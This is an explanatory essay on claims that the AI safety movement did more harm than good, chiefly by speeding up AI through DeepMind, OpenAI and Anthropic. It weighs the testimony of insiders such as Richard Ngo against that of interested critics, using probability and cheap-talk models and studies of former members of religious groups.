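# Who claims the AI safety movement has been net-negative, and why

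## What the claim says and who makes it

Some people argue that the movement to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe has been "net-negative", meaning that it has done more harm than good compared with what would have happened had it not acted. Most often they say that it sped up the technology its members feared, because people who worried about advanced AI drew money, talent and attention to it and helped start the companies that now lead the field. Others say that the movement frightened governments and the public, and so held back a technology that would have saved lives.

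The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, charities and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. One of its oldest organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, was founded in 2000. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for most of the time since that an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this worry to many more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Much of the movement's technical work is alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People usually contrast this with capabilities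 research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more.

Much of the AI safety movement's money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Effective altruists first became known for giving to global health charities, and some turned to AI during the 2010s. The largest EA funder of AI safety, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

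The claim concerns DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that people with ties to the safety movement helped get started. All three are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021.

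### Four premises

The version of the claim in which the movement hastened AI needs four things to be true:

1. Powerful AI is arriving earlier than it otherwise would have.
2. The movement caused part of that acceleration.
3. Earlier arrival is worse for the world than later arrival.
4. The movement's benefits are smaller than the harm it did.

As a rough formula, the movement is net-negative if *t* × *h* is greater than *B*, where *t* is the number of years by which it brought powerful AI forward, *h* is the harm done by each year of earlier arrival, and *B* is all the good the movement achieved. Evidence that safety researchers sped up AI bears only on *t*. If *h* is zero, or if faster AI is good, no amount of acceleration can make the movement net-negative under this formula. If *h* is large, the difference between a *t* of three months and a *t* of five years matters a great deal. The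 formula leaves out harms unrelated to timing, such as the concentration of power, but most of the public argument is about timing.

The premise that faster AI development is worse needs an argument, though nearly everyone in the safety movement takes it for granted. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper on the website of the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes a model in which firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe and slows arrival. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe once it arrives. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and that risk. So a movement that brought money into the field might have hastened AI as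 much as one that added competitors, but done a quite different amount of damage. Such a model can't establish what happened in the real industry, but it does show that one can't safely infer harm from speed alone.

Many people quoted in support of the net-negative claim assert only one or two of its four premises. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, is one example, despite the severity of his criticism. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) calls the alignment field "one of the biggest forces pushing AI capabilities forward over the last decade". That covers the premises about acceleration and its cause. But he takes no strong stance on whether AI will go well or badly, and in his second post, *Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale.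 He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power. These views are compatible with thinking that the movement has done more good than harm.

Commenters on Ngo's first post divide along the same lines. One grants that capabilities accelerated but denies that the harm outweighs the benefit, because they think Anthropic has done more good alignment research than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. Another asks what the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment. One commenter supplies the missing premise, that it is worse for AI to arrive sooner, by arguing that an early arrival leaves fewer years for slow, deep thinking that has to happen in sequence. Someone else doubts this premise and says that avoiding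 large language models would have been safer but not necessarily better.

According to the blog article *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that nobody had "done more to accelerate AGI" than Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that Altman also called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". The blog article says Altman may have been trolling. If he was serious, he was crediting one member of the movement with accelerating AGI, which he regards as an achievement. Anyone who cites the remark as evidence of harm needs a separate argument that the acceleration was harmful.

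Others only raise the question. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj, who came to effective altruism in about 2013, suggests that a forecast can be correct and still do damage by being made.

### Three weaker charges

Critics often accuse the movement of being ineffective, hypocritical or captured by industry. Each accusation could be true of a movement that did more good than harm, or of one that made no difference, but listeners take it to mean that the movement has been net-negative.

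An ineffective movement wastes money and careers. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay from inside the movement, asks whether AI safety has passed the point after which catastrophe is both likely and beyond the movement's control, and answers no. A yes would have meant that the movement had failed to prevent harm, not that it had caused harm. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a reply to Ngo, asks whether the movement could have acted otherwise. If winning a political fight inside an AI company takes half the staff, and only 5% share the movement's concerns, holding leaders to account would change very little. This is a fair objection to some of the blame, but it doesn't settle whether the movement made things worse. A group too weak to stop an industry can still help it along, because plenty of other people want to do the same. One of Ngo's commenters explains the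 whole history in much the same way, saying that advancing capabilities was much easier than advancing alignment.

Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses those who warn of human extinction of hypocrisy, describing them as among the industry's biggest champions. It also accuses them of accelerating AI, which is a separate charge because people's sincerity doesn't determine how much they influence when AGI arrives. Ngo, for example, thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, but he still holds them responsible.

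The charge of capture is that AI companies have come to steer the people who were supposed to restrain them. Its everyday version is "safety washing", or presenting commercial work as safety work, which a commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* finds "all over the place". Capture could well shrink the movement's benefits, and it could add to acceleration if safety researchers end up improving products. These are possible effects, and their size still has to be established. Regulatory capture is a different accusation, that established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Critics who make it usually have safety regulation in mind, and see the movement as the firms' helper or their excuse.

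### Who counts as the movement

None of the four premises can be tested until someone decides whose actions to count, and there is no agreed list of members. Ngo says that "AI safety" is now mainly useful as a name for a social cluster. He is more excited about the campaigners in it who want to pause or stop AI than about the rest, although he doubts that they think clearly enough about politics. In his first post, he says that the only branch of alignment research he would promote without reservation is agent foundations, the mostly mathematical study of what an agent is and how it reasons. A commenter there distinguishes MIRI, whose research the commenter thinks did not make matters significantly worse, from Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI. Another asks people to stop saying "alignment community" and to use a few more words. A reader of the critical essay *The failed strategy of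 artificial intelligence doomers* similarly objects to its talk of a single movement.

Most of these disputes would shift the verdict only a little, but it could reverse depending on whether Anthropic and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind count as part of the movement. People in these groups describe their work as safety research, and many entered the field through the movement. But they work for companies racing to build AGI, and some of their methods improved those companies' products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better.

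Whether a reader judges the movement net-negative can depend on whether they count Anthropic as part of it, even if their beliefs about what happened stay the same. To use invented numbers, a reader might think that everything the movement did outside the companies produced 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm. They might give Anthropic 8 units of benefit, for its safety research and for the presence of a leading company that worries about losing control of AI, and 20 units of harm, for adding a strong competitor to the race. Counting Anthropic brings the totals to 18 units of benefit and 24 of harm, so the movement is net-negative by 6 instead of net-positive by 6.

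Neither answer looks quite right for a company that the movement helped to create and doesn't control. A better method is to attribute to the movement only the share of Anthropic that would not exist without it. If that share is *s*, the balance in this example is 6 − 12*s*, which is negative when *s* is more than one half. Documents can at least partly answer how large that share is, and the method doesn't require deciding whether Anthropic belongs to the movement. For someone who thinks well of Anthropic and badly of the rest of the movement, it is leaving the company out that can make the total negative.

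Whichever boundary people choose, they have to apply it to both harms and benefits. A critic who blames the movement for Anthropic's part in the race must also credit it with Anthropic's research, and a defender who disowns the company can't cite that research as the movement's success. People also have to choose when to start counting. Ngo credits Anthropic with some laudable decisions, such as not releasing Claude before ChatGPT came out. He also says that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped to create the race by pushing OpenAI to build larger models when he worked there. An assessment that counts only Anthropic, from 2021 on, would leave out Amodei's work at OpenAI unless it also treated him as a member of the movement throughout.

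### The four groups of claimants

Four groups make the claim or statements close to it. Ngo represents the insiders, and Altman represents the heads of competing AI companies. The third group, the accelerationists, holds that AI should develop as fast as possible. Its best-known member is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued in essays of 2023 that slowing AI causes deaths and that safety rules would protect a cartel of large firms. The fourth group combines opponents of effective altruism with people who doubt that AGI is near, and is represented by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that people who wanted to slow AI down "instead have only accelerated it", and he blames too much uncritical acceptance of hype. The table gives each representative's position; others in the same group may differ.

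| Group | Representative | Alleged effect on AI | Harm in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside the safety community | Richard Ngo | Faster | Power in the hands of people who achieved the opposite of their aims |
| Heads of competing AI companies | Sam Altman | Faster | None; he presented the acceleration as an achievement |
| Accelerationists and their political allies | Marc Andreessen | Slower and more concentrated | Deaths that AI could have prevented; a market closed to newcomers |
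| Opponents of effective altruism and doubters of near-term AGI | Gary Marcus | Faster | A rush into AI, fed by exaggerated forecasts, before anyone has made it safe |

The four accuse the movement of different things. Andreessen's complaint requires that the movement slowed AI or threatened to, while Ngo's requires that it sped AI up. Both could be partly right if the movement sped AI up in the 2010s and obstructed it later, but then the two effects would work against each other, and anyone who called the total negative would have to say which of them did the damage.

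## How a speaker's interests affect the weight of a claim

A good deal of the evidence for the net-negative claim is somebody's word, and each of the four groups gains or loses something when the public accepts that word. A statement is evidence for its content to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Probability theory turns this into a rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

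The prior odds are how likely the listener thought the claim was before hearing the speaker, and the posterior odds are how likely the listener should think it is afterwards. P(says it | true) is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, and P(says it | false) is the probability that they would make it if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. When the ratio is 1, hearing the statement should not change the listener's odds, however eminent the speaker.

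Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener sees a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the safety movement has been net-negative. A researcher who has spent years in the movement then says that it has. The listener estimates a 30% chance that such a researcher would say this if it were true, because many would fail to notice or keep quiet, and a 5% chance if it were false. The researcher is therefore six times as likely to say it if it is true, so the odds rise to 2 to 1 and the listener's probability to 67%. Now suppose the speaker is the head of a competing company, who would have a 60% chance of saying it if it were true and a 50% chance if it were false. The ratio is then 1.2, and the listener's probability rises only to about 29%.

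The listener can discount the claim without thinking that the competitor is lying. People often come to believe what suits them, and a claim from someone who would sincerely believe it whether or not it was true carries the same weight as one from someone who would have made it up.

To weigh a claim, a listener needs to know how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. A single score for each speaker, such as "80% reliable", doesn't capture this, because someone who is right about nearly everything may still be almost certain to blame a competitor. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* connects the use of such scores with a formula by Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, and argues that it pushes people towards either rejecting testimony wholesale or trusting it on thin evidence.

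### What a biased speaker can still tell a listener

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that has a separate term for bias. A source is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable source always tells the truth. An unreliable source makes the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. The listener hears the claim with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* if it is true and (1 − *r*)*a* if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*)*a*).

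A speaker with a motive to make the claim has a high *a*. The table shows the effect on a listener who starts out thinking the claim is 25% likely to be true and the speaker is 50% likely to be reliable.

| Chance that an unreliable speaker would make the claim (*a*) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards | Belief that the speaker is reliable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 41% | 22% |
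| 0.5 | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 79% | 71% |

The last column shows that hearing a claim also changes how much the listener trusts the speaker. In this model, trust rises only if the listener already gave the claim a higher probability than *a*. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary people reason in roughly this way in simple test scenarios. This is sensible, but it makes double counting easy. A reader who thinks the net-negative claim is absurd will trust everyone who makes it less, and may then cite their poor credibility as a further reason to reject the claim. It's safer to judge a speaker's motives before considering whether the claim is plausible.

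Real people choose what to say based on how they expect others to react, so their unreliable answers aren't random, as Merdes and colleagues acknowledge. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and wants the listener to act somewhat differently from how the listener would act if they knew the full truth. They proved that the speaker can convey only a range in which the truth lies.

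Suppose that the amount by which the movement hastened AI is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a critic wants the public to settle on a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. If the public took the critic's figures at face value, the critic would add 0.1 to each of them. The public would learn to subtract it, the critic would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. The critic can credibly tell the public at most whether the amount is "a little", meaning below 0.3, or "a lot", meaning above it. The public then settles on the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "a little" and 0.65 for "a lot". A critic who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to shift the boundary. If the critic wanted a figure 0.25 or more above the truth, the public could not rely on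 even this two-way choice and would learn nothing from the critic's claims.

When a speaker with a stake in the matter says that the AI safety movement hastened AI "a lot", a listener can learn something from the claim. Saying "by five years" instead adds nothing unless there is some way to check the figure. This assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker leans and by how much. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if both want the same thing, but talk is worthless if one's gain is the other's loss.

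Listeners may also have to choose between someone neutral who knows little and someone biased who knows a lot. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader in this position. If the leader starts by consulting both advisers and the informed one becomes more biased, the leader can have reason to drop the politically aligned one, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further. Similarly, the people at AI companies who know most about what safety researchers did are often those with the most money and reputation at stake, and ignoring them would mean losing much of the first-hand evidence.

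### Statements against interest

A statement against interest harms the speaker's interests if listeners believe it. People seldom make such statements falsely, so P(says it | false) is small and the likelihood ratio can be large. Calvert, a political scientist, showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have good reason to seek out biased advice. Myers applied his theory to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader in a way that a neutral adviser can't. For example, if a minister who usually favours war advises against one, that war is probably a very bad idea.

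Voters seem to give less weight to endorsements that match a newspaper's political leaning. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) found that a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democratic presidential candidate moved fewer voters than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper. The same held in reverse for Republicans. *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), a summary of the research from Brown University, reports that the Dallas Morning News persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch when it endorsed George W. Bush over Al Gore. The Chicago Sun-Times, which the researchers' model gave a 58% chance of endorsing Gore, persuaded about 3% when it endorsed Bush. These figures can't show that the surprising endorsements were better advice.

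A speaker's interests are harder to judge when they have left an organisation. A former insider who criticises the safety movement may lose friends and cast doubt on years of their own work, which goes against their interests. But someone who has already resigned no longer risks the job, and may gain an audience, a new career or the satisfaction of having been right. Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to new religious movements, reports that the sociologist David Bromley described "apostate careers" in which former members earn much of their income from books and lectures against the group they left.

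An insider also risks more or less depending on what they admit and to whom. Saying "I did harm" is riskier than saying "my colleagues did harm", and saying either is riskier while still employed than a year after leaving. A confession that embarrasses someone in front of safety researchers may make them welcome among accelerationists. When a former OpenAI employee such as Richard Ngo criticises the alignment field, a reader has to judge what he stood to lose by that particular statement, because his past work in the field isn't enough to show it.

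### Former members of religious movements

Sociologists of religion have argued since the late 1970s about how far to believe people who leave a group and then denounce it. The AI debate also includes people in that position, though the comparison doesn't imply that AI safety is a religion.

The argument grew out of "deprogramming", in which parents hired someone to extract their grown children from a religious group, often by force, and talk them out of its beliefs. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes the case of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna. In 1975 her father led her into a hotel room, where deprogrammers tried to talk her out of her beliefs. After three nights she signed a prepared statement saying that she would have killed her parents if the group's leaders had ordered it. She rejoined the group that December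 and later said she had signed under duress.

Bromley and his colleague Anson Shupe formed their distrust of former members partly in reaction to forced deprogramming. In 1979, with J. D. Ventimiglia, they wrote about the "atrocity tales" of former members of the Unification Church. They said it was often difficult to establish whether the stories were true, but that this didn't matter for their purpose, which was to explain how such stories persuade people and justify action against a group. In 1998 Bromley distinguished apostates from ordinary defectors and whistleblowers. He defined an apostate as someone who leaves a group that society regards as subversive and works with its organised opponents to develop a story of its evils. Bryan Wilson, a leading scholar of sects, stressed that former members tend to explain their past allegiance by their own vulnerability and the leaders' manipulation.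 According to Kent and Swanson, he concluded that neither objective researchers nor courts should rely on their testimony.

Some evidence supports a milder version of this view. Statistical research in the 1980s found that former members who had gone through deprogramming, or who were in touch with anticult organisations, were the most likely to tell atrocity tales. But this doesn't establish how many of the stories were false, since people who suffered most may also have been the most likely to seek out a group's opponents.

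In a 1996 study, Benjamin Zablocki compared 176 believers from new religious communities with 105 former members who had turned against their groups, using 109 members of nonreligious communes as a control group. The former members' answers were no less consistent than those of the believers or the control group. That counts against the idea that former members are unusually unreliable witnesses, although a person can give the same wrong answer every time.

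Kent and Swanson looked for evidence outside the accounts. In two court cases between former and current members, they found most of the former members' information credible and reported that current members often lied. They also defend Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young. Bromley and Shupe had listed her 1875 memoir among the lurid tales, but modern historians still cite it, and one of them agrees with her about the disastrous migration of 1856, in which at least 220 Mormons died while hauling their belongings west in handcarts. Another book on Bromley and Shupe's list, Maria Monk's *Awful Disclosures*, was fiction written to pass as a memoir.

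Stephen Kent has a stake in this dispute because other sociologists attacked his own use of former members' accounts. Two court cases can't show how often such accounts are true, but they are enough counterexamples to refute a blanket rule against using them. Zablocki's result also counts against such a rule. The sensible policy is to check former members' claims one by one, and to check current members' claims just as carefully.

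Ann-Eliza Young could describe polygamy from experience. A former insider can likewise report that a manager ignored a warning or that a safety team's work went into a product. But the claim that AI arrived three years early as a result is an inference that depends on what would have happened without the AI safety movement. Nobody has experienced that, so insiders have no special knowledge of it.

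### Silence and repetition

Contented members rarely write exposés. Bitter Winter cites the sociologist Eileen Barker's finding that most members of the Unification Church left voluntarily and quietly within five years. Chryssides argues in *Moving Out* that the hostile former member who writes and gives interviews is only one type among several, though the one that gets the most media attention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have left a movement and that 2% of those who leave any movement publicly condemn it. We should then expect twenty condemnations even if the movement is harmless.

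Asking only the people who stayed leads to the opposite error. Kent and Swanson describe a 1993 study of the Church Universal and Triumphant whose team had no plans to interview former members. After a chance conversation, a few of the team met about 30 former members at the end of the study, but left their allegations out of the published results. People who work at AI companies also have reasons to stay silent, such as salaries, shares, friendships and a wish to keep influence. If an employee would stay silent with probability 0.95 when the company was doing harm and 0.98 when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is about 0.97, so the silence is only very weak evidence that the company is doing no harm.

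Silence is stronger evidence when the speaker had a strong reason to speak. If a campaigner eager to publicize damaging facts about the movement reports none, there may be none. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) shows how this inference can go wrong. In its model, a decision maker who knows that an expert is biased upwards takes the expert's silence as a sign that the true value is low. If the expert was silent only because they knew nothing, the decision maker ends up further from the truth than one who didn't know about the bias.

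Repetition makes a claim seem to have more independent support than it does. Suppose ten people say the movement hastened AI, and each statement alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all ten reached the conclusion independently, the ratios multiply to 1,024, which would take a listener from 25% to more than 99%. If nine of them read it in an essay by the tenth and passed it on, the combined ratio is still 2, and the listener should move only to 40%. Most real cases fall between these two, because critics who have never copied each other may still have read the same forums or worked for the same employer.

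In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested how people's trust in a speaker changes as they hear a series of reports supporting an unlikely claim. Trust fell after the first report and rose again as other speakers agreed, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. Suppose the claim starts at 30%, each speaker has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable speaker would support the claim half the time whether or not it was true. The model then predicts that trust in the first speaker falls from 50% to 38% after one report, then rises to 53% after a second and 61% after a third. Participants reduced their trust again when they learned that the speakers had all attended the same poor school. In *Testimony*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss a related effect: several independent witnesses to something odd can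 deserve more confidence than witnesses to something ordinary, because people who are guessing or serving different interests are unlikely to tell the same strange story.

Whether hearing a second biased speaker helps a listener depends on which way each speaker leans. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Sobel and Crawford's analysis to two experts who know the same facts and speak in turn. If both lean in the same direction, also consulting the more biased one adds nothing. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps unless both are extremists. A speaker's direction is the way they want to move the listener on the point at issue. A safety researcher who regrets having hastened AI and an executive who is grateful for it may disagree about nearly everything else, but they lean the same way on whether the movement hastened AI.

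### Testimony and argument

A speaker's interests matter when the listener has to take the speaker's word for something, but often a claim can be checked independently. Suppose a venture capitalist with large investments in AI argues that a licence costing $10 million would shut out a firm with annual revenue of $5 million. His investments are a reason to doubt him when he says that founders have told him in private how frightened they are. But they have no bearing on whether the firm could afford the licence, which anyone can work out from its accounts. Rejecting his argument because of who made it is the *ad hominem* fallacy. It is also a mistake to accept a weak argument because it was painful for the speaker to make, since people can be wrong about their own guilt.

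Most claims combine parts that depend on the speaker's word with parts that readers can check. One example is "We introduced the founders to their first investor, and without that money the company would never have caught up." The only evidence for the introduction may be the speaker's memory, but the investment should appear in documents. Readers can assess the counterfactual, that the company would never have caught up without the money, by asking who else was ready to invest.

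A speaker's motives still matter a little when readers can check the facts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts economic models of "cheap talk", in which a speaker can lie freely because nobody can verify the statement, with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold facts but not lie. An argument built from true documents may fit the second kind of model, with the inconvenient documents left out. If Sam Altman lists ways that Anthropic, his competitor, sped up the AI race, every item could be accurate, and a reader should still ask what OpenAI did in the same years.

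Four questions help to separate what a group knows from what it would say anyway:

1. What does the group gain if people believe it? Money, votes, recruits and vindication all raise the chance that it would make the claim even if the claim were false.
2. What does it risk? The cost has to fall on the speaker, at the time of speaking and in front of an audience whose opinion matters to them.
3. What did its members see for themselves? Someone who attended a meeting can testify to what people said there, but not to what the industry would have done without them.
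4. What can an outsider check? Grant records, published experiments and dates don't become less accurate when an interested party cites them, though a reader should look for the ones that party left out.

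## Testimony from people inside the safety community

Richard Ngo has given the fullest insider account of how the safety movement might have done damage. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked on its technical AGI safety team, left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, and went to OpenAI in 2021. In his two 2026 retrospectives, he covers events he took part in and names the people he holds responsible, including himself.

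### How a plan for safety sped up AI

The movement's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so that people would know how to control powerful AI by the time they could build it. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work that made modern chatbots possible, and called it alignment research. He blames bad reasoning by individuals and a lack of courage in the community around them.

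The bad reasoning was about marginal effects, the difference one person's choice makes if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. A researcher deciding whether to build a better chatbot can always imagine a less careful rival building it anyway, which makes the researcher's contribution look tiny. Nobody can check these imagined futures, so people can pick the one that favours the job they already want. Ngo compares this to an investor who agrees the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

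In 2022 the rivals were often other safety researchers, because people who had entered the field out of worry about AI were helping to develop similar chatbots at all three companies. Suppose, hypothetically, that each team estimates that if it held back, one of the others would release a chatbot three months later. Each team then considers itself responsible for three months of acceleration, which adds up to nine months. But if all three had held back, the delay might have been three years, so the teams together have overlooked 27 months of acceleration even though each team's own calculation was correct. Ngo does not estimate the actual delay.

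He also distrusts arguments about "overhang", which is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in what AI can do. Some safety researchers concluded that making progress early was safer, while there was less computing power to exploit. Ngo objects that people used this to defend speeding up whatever they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would slow AI down later. One commenter thinks he has misread the argument. According to the commenter, everyone agreed that early progress would bring dangerous AI sooner, but because fewer chips would exist then, the most dangerous stage would last longer and leave more time to react. If that version is sound, a researcher could have believed it without self-deception.

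Ngo says members of the community lacked the courage to criticise powerful people in public and made a virtue of assuming good faith. As a result, he says, they gave Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years. Ngo recently reread a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he is horrified by how sycophantic he was.

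Sam Marks leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are). He compared some safety researchers to engineers who improve weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy and set his own version in 1905. In it, campaigners talk so much about the devastation of the next great war that governments set up new weapons departments. Leading campaigners join these departments and build weapons so precise that they attract large amounts of money. By then nobody can tell which campaigners still want to prevent the war, which have deceived themselves and which are lying.

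### What Ngo saw and what he inferred

Much of this case depends on what other people were thinking. Ngo's grounds range from his own memory to guesswork:

| What Ngo says | How he knows |
|---|---|
| The pull of money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI | His own motives |
| John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project | Remembers hearing it at OpenAI |
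| Altman argued that faster progress towards AGI would reduce a computing overhang | Heard it in person in 2022 or 2023; Altman also wrote it in a blog post |
| Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher then at OpenAI, did not support scaling up GPT-2, an early language model | Christiano told him |
| ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web" | A researcher on the team at the time told him |
| Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up the field | Inferred from Amodei's role in the work; since retracted |
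| People were mostly looking for reasons to do what they already wanted to do | Inferred from their arguments and careers |

Ngo's memory of WebGPT has some outside support. The justification for the project was roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. In the comments on *What just happened?*, someone who worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good reason to expect the project to help. So people did make the argument, but the commenter doesn't recognise their own reasoning in Ngo's account, and mainly concludes from it that they had been right.

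Another commenter, who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018, says researchers there were supposed to answer questions about the risk of human extinction by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". According to the commenter, changing this took months of internal argument, and the resistance came from middle managers, not from the top. The commenter adds that the training is still too ingrained for them to say much about DeepMind's distrust of other companies. This is good first-hand evidence that fear of controversy kept safety researchers from speaking freely, but it concerns an employer's rules, while Ngo mostly blames the safety community's own habits.

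The charge Ngo retracted concerned OpenAI's 2020 "scaling laws" paper. It showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size, and Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. He had said that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even this paper, and contrasted him with outsiders who kept their discoveries quiet. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. Another reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had based his claim on Amodei's roles as team leader and senior author. He still found it odd that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes, but he withdrew the claim.

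Ngo was not yet at OpenAI when the paper came out, so on this point he knew no more than any outsider who had the author list. His retraction is also not quite complete. Elsewhere in the post he still treats the paper's release as evidence that Amodei wasn't following a sensible plan, which is a weak inference if Amodei argued against releasing it. But he corrected himself publicly within days, on a point that had helped his case, which is a reason to trust the claims he has kept.

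### The charge is mainly one of self-deception

When a commenter called Lukas asked how large the harms were, Ngo said that size was not his main point. He thinks the field has produced "a discrediting amount of rationalizations" for work that drove much of the progress in capabilities. Ngo is the best-known insider witness for the net-negative claim, but he does not make the claim himself, because he doesn't feel able to show that a clear-eyed accounting would find the harms greater than the benefits.

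Ngo also faced an objection to the word "pessimization". One commenter argued that to pessimize a goal is to leave it worse off than if you had done nothing. The commenter's example was that effective altruists might have helped animals much more if none of them had gone to work on AI, but they still helped animals more than if the movement had never existed. Similarly, safety researchers may have done less for alignment than they could have while still doing more than nothing. Even a commenter with some sympathy for Ngo's view finds it implausible that the safety community has left alignment worse off, at any given level of capability, than if it had never existed, but plausible that the community did worse than it would have with obvious alternatives, such as staying out of the companies.

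The net-negative claim depends on a comparison with a world without the movement. Ngo's evidence mostly supports a different claim, that alignment might be in better shape today if the researchers he criticises had refused to join AI companies. But comparing alignment at the same level of capability ignores how much sooner that level arrived, so neither commenter has shown that the movement did more good than harm.

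Ngo proposes a norm that, in such disputes, when someone defends their work by appealing to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate, others should assume the person is rationalising unless that person has shown unusual integrity, for example by openly opposing their boss's research strategy. Lukas would rather let people try their best to reason about what would have happened, even though some will fool themselves. Ngo's norm would also weaken the case against the movement, since anyone who says AI would have come years later without it is appealing to a counterfactual just as hard to evaluate.

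### Motive and hindsight

Several replies to *What just happened?* accept much of the history but reject Ngo's account of why people acted as they did. One commenter thinks ordinary disagreement explains more than motivated reasoning does. Someone who expects AI systems to do most future alignment research will worry less about making them more capable now, and may be wrong without being dishonest. Another commenter finds it laughable to deny that AI researchers were drawn in partly by interesting projects and good pay. This person remembers Amodei staying up late to write code when he first got excited about machine learning, and saying something like "wow, I think I could actually be really good at this!" Enjoying the work is a simpler motive than any theory about overhang, and it is compatible with caring about safety.

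Christiano's career fits poorly with the idea that people follow prestige. He left OpenAI to do theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, made a similar move. Ngo answers that a few years at an AI company bring most of the rewards a person can get there, so these departures aren't very inconsistent with his view. But if a desire for prestige is compatible with both joining a famous company and leaving it for an obscure organization, a researcher's career provides very little evidence about their motives. Ngo prefers not to speculate about individuals and says that the general pattern is strong enough. That pattern shows that safety researchers took jobs at AI companies, which nobody disputes, but not how many of them deceived themselves.

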